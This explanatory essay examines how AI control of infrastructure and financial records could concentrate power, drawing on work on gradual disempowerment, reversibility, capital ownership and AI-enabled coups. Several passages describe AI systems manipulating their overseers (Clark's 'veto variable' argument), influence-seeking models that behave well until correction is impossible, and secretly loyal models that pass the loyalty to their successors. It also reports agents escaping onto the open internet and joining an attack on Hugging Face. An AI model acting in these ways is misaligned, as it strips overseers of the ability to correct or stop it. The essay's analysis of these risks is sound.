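# Could AI control of infrastructure and financial records concentrate power?

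## What it means to control infrastructure and financial records

Modern societies depend on shared systems such as electricity grids, data centres, payment networks, and the records that establish who owns what. Companies and governments have begun using AI to help run them. One worry is that the AI will make mistakes. Another is that whoever ends up directing these systems, whether a few people or the AI itself, could gain power over everyone else that nobody meant to give them and that might be impossible to take back.

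*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. On average, they gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 11% if they take cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. These figures are expert opinion, and there is no track record to check them against. The category also included the unequal sharing of AI's benefits, so the 18% is not an estimate of the risk from AI control of grids and payment systems in particular.

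### Levers and ledgers

A lever is a system that lets whoever holds it allow, refuse or redirect something many others need. For example, a caretaker with the key to an apartment block's main water valve can cut off every flat without owning the flats or the water. Grid control rooms, payment networks and large stocks of compute are levers on a larger scale. Compute here means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems.

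A ledger is a record that settles who owns or owes what. A common example is the balance in a banking app. The customer has that money because the bank's records show that the bank owes it, not because the bank has set aside cash in the customer's name. A government file listing who gets a pension this month works in much the same way. So does a blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep in common.

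Controlling infrastructure or financial records may mean having any of four abilities. The first is seeing the data, such as who pays whom or how much electricity each district uses. The second is refusing service, as when a bank blocks a card. The third is setting the terms on which others get service, such as the price, the order of priority and the rules for joining. The fourth, for those who hold financial records, is changing what the records say.

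Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. An auditor, for example, may be able to read every entry in a bank's books without being able to change one. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who can restrain AI developers, does not count warning, auditing or recommending as control. That is fair, but seeing the data often makes the other abilities usable, because a holder who cannot tell customers apart can only refuse all of them. Setting terms attracts less notice than refusal and may matter more from day to day. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes how this works for compute, where control affects who can develop advanced models, run them at scale and reach downstream markets, and who stays dependent on an outside supplier.

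Rewriting the record is the most serious of the four. Someone whose bank freezes their account can still go to court to claim the money, but if the balance has been changed to zero, they must first prove they had money there, and the best evidence would have been the ledger. Much then depends on whether there is a copy that whoever controls the ledger cannot access. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, proposes that the law should guarantee such copies for essential medical and financial records.

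### Who would hold the power

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The basis could be law, force or a password, and a caretaker who never touches the valve still has power over the tenants. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, build on Weber and call power concentration extreme only when AI lets a single actor or small group acquire power, that group severely disempowers most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Power concentration in the plainer sense means only that a small group, or a set of AI systems, becomes able to secure the outcomes it wants over everyone else's resistance.

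An AI system that runs the valve could hold the power itself, if it pursued its own aims and people could not stop it. The power could instead belong to its operator, meaning the person or body that can instruct, change or switch off the system, or to the state, which could compel the operator.

A government can control access to AI models that a private company runs. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez notes that the order was an export control, and that no American law written for AI specifies how anyone may halt a running system. Anthropic controlled access to the models and publicly disputed the order, but it complied.

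"The operator" may also be several parties. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to take actions by itself. Perez counts at least six places where an agent can be halted: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. The developer, the customer, a cloud company and a utility may each control one or two of these. Halting the work at one place can leave it running at another.

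A loss of control can be serious without concentrating power, because the control may pass to no one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose this ability without any AI gaining it. Suppose an automated payment system misdirects pensions in ways that nobody can diagnose. The ministry and the pensioners have both lost control, but nobody has gained the ability to impose anything on them.

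All this concerns delegation, which means letting an AI system take decisions that a person or institution used to take. A cyberattack is a different danger. In July 2026, by Perez's account, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another and escaped onto the open internet, where 700 of them joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which did not rely on the agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it. An institution that delegates has chosen to use the system, pays for it and may have come to rely on it, and better security does not remove that reliance. Saeri and colleagues also separated the two dangers in their survey, where AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks received 21%. The boundary can blur because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a system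 with a legitimate job may have more technical access than anyone authorised.

### The right to stop and the means to stop

An institution that delegates a task often keeps the right to take it back. Formal reversibility means that someone has the legal right to end the arrangement. Practical reversibility also requires that the institution can take the task back in time, at a bearable cost, and with a working fallback, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that can do the task if the AI system is no longer available.

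Sienicki and Sienicki, whose paper analyses how AI-related failures might become irreversible, explain how an organisation can keep the right to control an AI system but lose the means. As it relies on the system for an important function, its people may lose the knowledge, resources or organisation they would need to work without it. Legal authority and physical access to the machines do not change, but switching off the system now means losing the function too. The pressure to keep it running therefore grows, even if people have begun to doubt it.

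One proposed formula expresses the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors, C = f(L, O, A, I, D, B). The factors are people's ability to locate the process (L), observe what it does (O), find someone with effective authority (A) and isolate the relevant parts (I), how far important functions depend on the system (D), and how much independent fallback exists (B). The formula has no numerical values for these factors and no particular form for f, so it predicts nothing. It is still useful as a checklist because it shows that a contract clause allowing termination supplies at most one of the six.

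*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, uses two imaginary hospitals to show the gap between formal authority over an AI system and the practical ability to replace it. In the first, an oversight committee can order the system off, but the hospital has no safe way to keep the service going without it. In the second, the hospital could easily move to a different system, but no responsible body has to consider well-founded evidence against the present one. Tran counts a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as stronger evidence that an institution can leave a system than a termination right or a list of rival vendors. These precautions cost money and can make an institution less efficient in the short run, so there is reason to expect institutions to take too few of them.

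Perez tried to measure what is missing when nobody stops a harmful system. In a public database of AI incidents, he found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 cases. In 632 of them, a stop had been possible but did not happen. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of those, and technical capacity was missing in the other 126. For highly autonomous systems the pattern reversed, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. These figures are rough, because two language models did most of the coding and agreed on only 60% of their judgments about whether a stop was feasible. The database also covers all kinds of AI harm, including many deepfakes, so its proportions are weak evidence about grids or banks. Still, the reversal suggests that new legal powers alone would not be enough to stop the kind of AI system that might control infrastructure or financial records.

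Stopping an agent also does not reverse the payments it has already sent or the records it has changed. For this reason Perez would have the law impose a waiting period on certain actions, so that someone could intervene after an agent orders a transfer, for example, but before it settles.

### Five premises

The full argument from delegation to a lasting concentration of power needs five premises.

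1. Delegation pays. An AI system may be more capable, cheaper or more reliable than the people who did the work, so each handover can be sensible by itself. Organisations under pressure to produce then tend to delegate more and more, according to *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents. The main objection is that an organisation can hand over work while keeping authority, since it sets the limits on its agents and can revise them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, treats that as the standard assumption but also gives a reason for doubt: a system that chooses which options managers see can acquire real authority while they go on signing the decisions.

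2. Delegation spreads to systems on which others depend. Electricity, transport, communications and finance can all gain from automation. If many providers adopt the same model, Sienicki and Sienicki warn, a single weakness could make several services fail together, and a failure in one service could also bring down the next. Against this, industries such as aviation, nuclear energy and finance have long practice in managing hazards and can keep AI away from the decisions where its failure would do most damage.

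3. Dependence gives power to whoever directs the AI. Stead and Hobbs argue that an actor in control of indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments and industries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that reliance on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services can limit a state's ability to maintain essential services and enforce its own rules. The number of operators matters a great deal here. If a thousand utilities each directed their own system, the public would depend heavily on AI and no one would have power over all of it. Even a dominant supplier, a sceptic can say, has to reckon with competitors, courts and a government that can give it orders. That limits the supplier, although an order of the June 2026 kind moves the power to the government and does not disperse it.

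4. Human alternatives decay. An airline does not build its aircraft, Perez points out, but it keeps engineers and flight data of its own and can challenge the manufacturer. Institutions that deploy AI cannot inspect the model in that way. None of the continuity rules and AI laws that he examined obliges a hospital, bank or utility to be able to serve people without AI. Yet nothing forces an institution to let its skills lapse, and one that pays for trained staff and regular drills can keep a fallback alive.

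5. Past some point, reversal fails. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the influence that people have at a given moment from the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. Little influence today does not establish a poor chance of recovery. They supply the best objection themselves: a disruption can last a very long time without being permanent, so a claim of permanence needs evidence about what blocks every realistic way back.

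The fifth premise makes the largest claim and has the least evidence behind it. Even a weaker version would be troubling, because reversal might be possible but take longer than people can go without electricity or wages, and whoever had control could extract a great deal in the meantime. The premises also don't specify how power would change hands. It might happen through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps. It might also happen through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI in place of human supporters. Either might end in lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it.

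To apply the argument to a specific case, we can ask who has control, who can take it back, how long that takes, and what alternative remains. These questions work equally well when a person or an ordinary computer program has control. In June 2026, Anthropic controlled the two Claude models, and the US government could compel it to act. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the public model down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites, and worldwide access returned 19 days after the order. Customers could meanwhile use other public models, some of which, Anthropic argued, had comparable capabilities.

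## The argument that people lose influence gradually

Gradual disempowerment would have no clear dates, unlike the US order against Anthropic's models, where everyone could see when it took effect and when access came back. People might realize only afterwards that they could no longer steer the economy or the state.

The modern version of this argument goes back to Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the observation that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any, and a fund manager can increase a client's wealth on paper without giving the client more control over real resources. As companies and governments pursue such measures with stronger tools, the results drift away from what people wanted. People correct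 the measures for a while, but the corrections become too complicated for them to work out, so they delegate those too. Human control weakens without any clear moment of failure, which Christiano describes as "going out with a whimper". The essay also describes a more abrupt failure, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems behave well while that helps them gain influence, and stop once people could not recover from many systems failing together.

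Two years later, Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people would eventually be unable to undo the delegation. He imagined 100 billion AI employees doing the world's work. People would have no other way to get that work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to remove them. The lack of an alternative would be a problem even if all the employees were perfectly obedient.

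### Six claims about institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, built a general argument around the economy, culture and the state. They use the word "alignment" for how far an institution, or an AI system, satisfies what people want. The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees this.
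2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If they come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Misalignment in one institution can make it worse in the others.
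6. If all of them drift together, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence gradually even if no AI system seeks power and every system does exactly what its operator asked, so they don't expect better alignment of individual systems to be enough. This goes further than Christiano's essay, which describes a world in which researchers have failed to make AI do what its users intend. A sceptic could therefore accept Christiano's argument and reject theirs. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

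The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues call it explicit alignment when people deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need people. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Shops stock what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. Governments have reason to educate the citizens who will pay taxes and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order to shoot.

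Two figures in the paper indicate how much the US economy still depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Labour's share held through electrification and the arrival of computers, so it could equally suggest that people keep finding new work as technology changes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to more complex work, but AI may be able to do that work too. Both figures also measure money, which is an imperfect guide to who makes decisions. A power company could keep all its staff and let software decide everything about the grid, or lay off most of them and leave the decisions with its directors.

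### Why each handover makes sense

Kulveit and colleagues give four incentives for companies to adopt AI and trust it with authority, including competition, scale and uneven regulation. A company that has a person approve every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and it may lose customers. An engineer needs years of training, while a company can copy a model for the cost of the computing power. Employers owe minimum wages, safety measures and payroll taxes for human workers, and little of that applies to AI. The paper's description of AI rules in January 2025 as a "regulatory vacuum" was too strong, since the EU and China had already adopted binding ones, but regulation did add more to the cost of human workers than to the cost of AI.

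The remaining incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, takes effect before the AI is ready. Suppose a grid company expects software to run its control room in ten years. It has little reason to train new controllers, and young engineers have little reason to choose the job. After ten years, the company has few people who could do the work, so automation looks necessary whether or not the software is good enough.

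Governments have their own reasons to use AI in place of people. They compete with other states, and AI could make administration cheaper. AI officials also won't take bribes, build a rival power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, if rulers can control them.

*Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will at first probably compete for jobs with people who use AI assistants rather than with autonomous AI. If the assistants change the values expressed in a team's work, and such teams win because they are faster, the work can drift away from human values even though a person still approves all of it. This is a conjecture about how private conversations might add up to a social change, which would be hard to detect by counting the remaining jobs.

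The result could be mild or severe. In the milder case, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but they control less and less of what happens. The paper compares this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In the severe case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run companies might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things people need because other customers pay better.

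Wages might be a poor warning sign of either. The paper includes a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which pay rises at first and collapses before automation is complete. The model assumes that the fraction of tasks only people can do falls to zero by a fixed date, which many critics doubt. If the assumption holds, automation would appear to be going well for workers in the years just before their pay collapsed.

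Chin and colleagues point out that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems, much as passengers reach their destination without flying the aircraft. So showing that AI makes more and more decisions isn't enough to establish that people are disempowered. Proponents of the argument also have to show that people lose the ability to change direction.

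### How pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in any direction. Governments can regulate companies that stop serving people, and voters can replace governments that stop serving them, but companies can also influence governments and voters. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same. The profits would pay for more influence, which could bring more profits.

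They also argue that when one institution rescues people, it can leave them more dependent on it. If AI did most of the work and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would no longer be poor, but they would rely on the government for their income, and the government would no longer rely on them for taxes. Economists and political scientists have studied something similar in rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens can listen to them less, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

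For this reason *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that the tax should be in place before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. Its version of the oil comparison goes too far, because it lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both are fairly rich countries that spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political say, so their citizens are closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil income seems to reduce a government's need for its citizens without determining how it treats them, and institutions built earlier can survive.

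*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses the work of Kulveit and colleagues together with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" theory of AI risk. In Kasirzadeh's theory, lesser harms from manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build up and make society less resilient, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not require a collapse. Power stations and payment systems might work better than ever while people lose their say in how to use them, so checking only for failures would not reveal the problem.

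### How quickly a share could shrink

Neither account gives a rate. The following calculation is an original illustration and comes from none of the works cited. Divide all economic resources into those that people direct and those that AI directs, and suppose that the AI-directed part grows faster by d a year. If people start with a share h0, their share after t years is

h(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − h0)/h0) · e^(dt)).

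The fraction (1 − h0)/h0 is the starting ratio of AI-directed to human-directed resources, and e^(dt) is the factor by which that ratio has grown. With h0 = 95% and a gap of 10 percentage points, the human share falls to about 87% after ten years and 72% after twenty. It reaches half after about 29 years and 5% after another 29.

| Gap in growth rates (d) | Years until people direct half, starting from 95% | Years, starting from 99% |
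|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 147 | 230 |
| 5 points | 59 | 92 |
| 10 points | 29 | 46 |
| 20 points | 15 | 23 |

People need not become poorer as they lose influence. If human-directed resources grow by 3% a year and AI-directed resources by 13%, people direct about 2.4 times as much at the halfway point as they did at the start. Their disempowerment is relative, which helps explain why they might tolerate it.

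This result depends on strong assumptions, above all that the people who own AI capital do not direct it. If a company's AI system does what a shareholder tells it to do, the company's resources belong in the human share, however fast they grow. If every AI system had such an owner, h would stay at 100% for any value of d. The formula also keeps the gap constant for decades, although shortages of energy or chips might close it. Nobody has measured h, and for now both the 95% and the 10 points are invented. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

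It also leaves out politics. Suppose a government returns a fixed fraction r of AI-directed resources to human direction each year. If r is smaller than d, the human share then settles at r/d instead of falling towards zero. With a gap d of 10 points, people end up directing half of the economy if r is 5%, and a fifth if r is 2%. If r is at least as large as d, AI never gains a lasting share. So a moderate countermeasure could stop the decline if the government keeps applying it.

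### Does ownership keep people in charge?

Today people own the machines, companies and data centres. A share in a company is an entry in a ledger, and it gives its owner power only if managers, courts and police act on it. The dispute is over whether they, or the AI systems that replace them, would keep acting on it.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's newsletter, gives reasons to expect owners of capital to do very well. It explains that machines and workers have so far needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, each piece earns less and wages rise. Robots that can do all work would remove this limit. The share of income going to owners of capital would then rise towards 100%, and almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the transition,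 or to their heirs.

On this account, humans still own the economy, but only a small number of them do. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The essay puts the Gini coefficient for ownership of public company shares at well over 0.9, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is one person owning everything. It concludes that inequality would become extreme without a global and highly progressive tax on capital. Ownership might therefore keep h high even as most people lost their influence.

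In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in control. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and ran the government, so they seem to have been ideally placed to profit from factories and railways. Yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence.

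Millidge gives several reasons why human owners might lose influence too. The most valuable form of capital changes, as it did from farmland to factories, and existing owners may hold the wrong kind. Spreading investments across the whole economy only partly helps, because much of the growth happens in new companies that ordinary investors cannot buy. Owners also can't capture all the value of an activity they don't understand, so some of it goes to others. Even small losses compound. If the original owners keep 99% of their share in each round of growth, they have less than half of it left after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Finally, managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers might know more still and act faster than anyone could follow.

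The argument about managers is the most relevant to the share formula because it separates owning a company from directing it. The ledger could list human owners for every company long after those owners had stopped deciding anything. *What failure looks like* describes a similar situation, in which investors try to use their profits to change the world and their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. The argument about leaks requires the further assumption that AI systems hold property of their own, perhaps through companies that no human owns, because value that leaks from one person to another stays in human hands.

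Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* challenged its use of history. One objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families that survived revolutions, land reform and conquest, and that few of the old landowning class still live from rents. Both sides may be right, since a family can keep its money but lose its power to govern.

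A more fundamental objection in the same discussion is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy had their own ambitions, while AI systems that reliably served their owners would be more like industrialists and workers devoted to making the aristocrats richer. Owners would have managers they could trust and advisers who understood the new economy as well as anyone. This objection holds only if developers can build such systems without making them less competitive than systems that serve nobody, so much of the dispute over ownership is about alignment.

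Millidge thinks that in a peaceful transition people would probably live better than now, that their loss of economic power could take decades or centuries, and that their political power would last longer. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, also relies on political power when it responds to the worry about disempowerment. It says that people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains, especially to those who lose their jobs. But this redistribution, the r in the calculation above, continues only while governments have to respond to voters, and people without shares would depend on it almost entirely.

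### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička mainly objects that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to another. Real societies also have feedback that works against a trend. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers, even though disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, and campaigners have gone on hunger strike against the development of advanced AI.

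Resistance could also produce a conflict that the gradual scenarios leave out. Jedlička imagines one bloc of people whose income depends on AI and another of people who have lost their jobs or their autonomy to it. Countries may also diverge, with some reversing course while others continue. The EU has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls its economy, so neither has to follow the American path.

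Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "Not necessarily." They argue that pressure spreads from one institution to the next. People who want to use the state to protect their place in the economy will find that companies are already spending money to influence it. The paper adds that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues touch on opposition, but they expect it to fail.

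Whether resistance would lose depends on how strong it is, which neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues say. In terms of the share formula, Jedlička describes forces that raise r, the amount people win back each year, and Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that lower it. Both could be at work at once. The historical cases don't settle the question either. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. A strike is a use of implicit alignment, and it works only while someone needs the strikers. Resistance should therefore be most effective early, when AI still depends on people to build, repair and supply it, but the danger is also least visible then.

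The point about different countries is a stronger objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries which hold back on AI may fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least influence. That might happen, but a country can be poorer than its neighbours and still decide how its own power grid runs. It would lose control at home only if stronger countries imposed their will on it or it imported the AI it had chosen not to build.

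*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they appear, and guesses that these scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and refusing help from an aligned AI could be a serious mistake.

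Waiting is reasonable if people can still act when the problem becomes clear, which depends on whether they have kept a fallback. The economist Jon Danielsson has warned about dependence on AI in finance for similar reasons. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that keep moving staff and money from long-term work to the latest crisis. These governments lost the capacity to recover after 15 to 20 years. Adding procedures for challenging AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important problems delayed the loss to 25 to 35 years. The point of no return is built into the model, so the simulation is not evidence that real governments have one. It illustrates how a safeguard might delay a loss without preventing it, if the safeguard depends on the experts who are leaving.

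### A single well-meaning system

Most of the argument so far depends on competition, but Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a single system with no competitors could also erode human authority, even if its goal were people's welfare. If Clark is right, one carefully designed public system would not necessarily be safer than many rival companies.

Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity supply, and a group of officials can override it or switch it off. If the system expects intervention to set back its goal, then anything that makes intervention less likely increases how much of the goal it expects to achieve, other things being equal. Even a system that cares about welfare could see some interventions as harmful, because officials might intervene in response to a lawsuit or an election, and not only because the system is harming people.

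Clark considers four ways the system could respond: accept the risk and comply, make itself indispensable, influence the officials, or remove their ability to intervene. A system with the goal of human welfare would have no reason to get rid of the population. But making people unwilling to use the off switch would not obviously harm anyone. The officials would keep their legal powers but never use them, so the arrangement would be reversible formally but not in practice.

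Clark argues that the harm of manipulating officials may not deter a system that values welfare, because the officials are few. If 1,000 people oversee a system that serves eight billion, for example, the harm to them is a tiny part of total welfare. On Clark's assumptions, that harm deters manipulation only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the fraction of its goal that the system would gain. In this example their share is about one in eight million, so almost any gain would outweigh the harm. The calculation sets the maximum value of the goal equal to the population's total welfare, which Clark acknowledges is a stipulation with no evidence behind it.

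Several things could keep a system from manipulating the officials who oversee it. Its goal might count being governed by an unaccountable power as a harm to everyone, so that the harm would grow with the population. A designer might forbid manipulating overseers outright, whatever the benefits. The system might also expect the officials to catch its mistakes, and so want them to keep intervening. Clark's argument applies only to a system that sees no such value in correction, and whether real systems are like that is an open question. Where the officials are unlikely to intervene anyway, manipulation may not be worth the effort. The argument is only that such a system has an incentive to manipulate its overseers, which does not mean that any particular system will do so.

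Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on many systems under competitive pressure, while Clark's depends on one system that is confident in its own judgment. Breaking up a monopoly or slowing a race would not remove the incentive that Clark describes. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a system had acted on that incentive, since officials may stop intervening because the system works well. For Clark, their restraint is trust if they have an accurate view of what the system does and could still switch it off, and capture if the system has distorted what they see. Officials who get all their information about the grid from the system that runs it cannot tell whether they trust it in this sense or have been captured. Once a system becomes too capable for anyone to evaluate, even an honest one can no longer earn this kind of trust, because nobody has good grounds to give it.

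## The argument that a few people use AI to take control

In Clark's example, officials lose power without anyone trying to seize it, and they may not even notice. Other writers worry that people who want power would use AI to get it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed help from many people who could refuse, and that AI might soon do their work without refusing.

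This danger exists even if AI works as intended. An AI system that reliably obeys its operator is safer in most ways, but it is also more useful to an operator who is planning a coup.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as head of government. Much of the army refused to fight them, and the elected ministers fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and a general strike shut down transport and cut off much of the city's gas, water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days, and the elected government returned. The people who ran the financial records and infrastructure he needed had defeated him by refusing to work for him.

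Taking power may require few active helpers. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points to cases in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Ruling afterwards takes far more people, since someone has to collect taxes, pay pensions and keep the electricity on. Other large undertakings also need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone leading that many people has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable.

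An operator with enough compute could run a million copies of one model instead of relying on human workers. The copies would not go on strike, and none would warn a journalist unless its training led it to. As AI took over more of the army, the civil service and the utilities, fewer people could stop a ruler by refusing to work. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) describes modern democracy as a historical exception that arose under unusual conditions, which may not last. People's power to refuse could be one of those conditions.

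Copies of a model might also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. Soldiers who object to an order don't know how many others will join them, but if a model had learned to reject illegal orders, all its copies would reject them at once, leaving a plotter worse off than Kapp was. So the danger depends on whom AI systems obey and who can use the most capable ones.

### Three things that would make a coup easier

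Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

AI systems could become loyal to leaders without anyone intending harm. A government might buy AI for its ministries and army and have it follow the head of government's orders, as a good employee would. But a prime minister could then give an illegal order, such as telling the treasury's system to stop paying the courts or to cut off funds to a city that the opposition governs. A human clerk could ask for the order in writing, delay it or leak it, but a system built to follow orders might not. Parliament would still have the right to reverse the order, but if the treasury had let its payments staff go, there might be nobody who could make the payments without the system.

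Davidson and colleagues' argument relies more on military force than on control of money. Opponents without money can still occupy a parliament building, and a ruler who has lost public support needs someone to remove them. Drones and robots that obey one person could remove them without any soldier's consent. Control of payments would make a seizure of power easier and less visible, but it would not replace force.

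A secret loyalty is harder to deal with, because the people using the system don't know about it. Someone with access to a developer's training process trains a model to serve their interests while appearing to work normally. The model then helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. By the time anyone exploits the loyalty, the army, the ministries and the utilities may all be using models that have it.

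Infrastructure matters more in this case. If a thousand utilities each direct their own AI system, but all the systems run on the same model and it is secretly loyal to one person, that person might be able to cut off electricity across the country. Power would seem to be divided among the utilities, and no contract would reveal the loyalty. In a bank or a treasury, the model might hide the purchases that a plotter needs to make. The operators can't start to take back control until they discover the loyalty, and restoring an earlier version of the model may not remove it.

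The 80,000 Hours profile includes an invented story in which nobody uses force. A company called Apex AI supplies a US government council with security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, and holds three of the council's nine seats. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival control of 60% of the compute for American AI. The council's economic models then predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. The models are secretly biased towards Apex, and less advanced models can't detect the bias. The story depends on the council having no analysis of its own to compare with Apex's, and a real government could avoid that.

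It is uncertain whether anyone could build a secret loyalty this dependable. It would have to get past colleagues and auditors, stay hidden through years of ordinary use, and then work the first time in a situation the plotter could not rehearse.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use much better AI than anyone else. Companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. People with exclusive access might use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computers. The profile describes how a company or country with a strong advantage in hacking could disable many military AI systems at once or turn them against a government. The same skill would presumably work on a power grid or a payment network. Better security would help, because this would be an attack rather than a misuse of control already handed to AI. Exclusive access depends most on compute, because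 whoever controls the largest data centres can decide who runs the best models.

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, one remedy Hadshar suggested was to give several branches of government the best AI systems. A legislature could then use equally good tools to check what the executive was doing. Hadshar also described how power might become concentrated without a coup or any rule-breaking that a court or an army would recognise. In this scenario, elections continue and the candidate who offers people the most generous benefits wins, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe.

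### How likely is it?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The essay appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, and nonplus is the name under which its author posts on the forum LessWrong.

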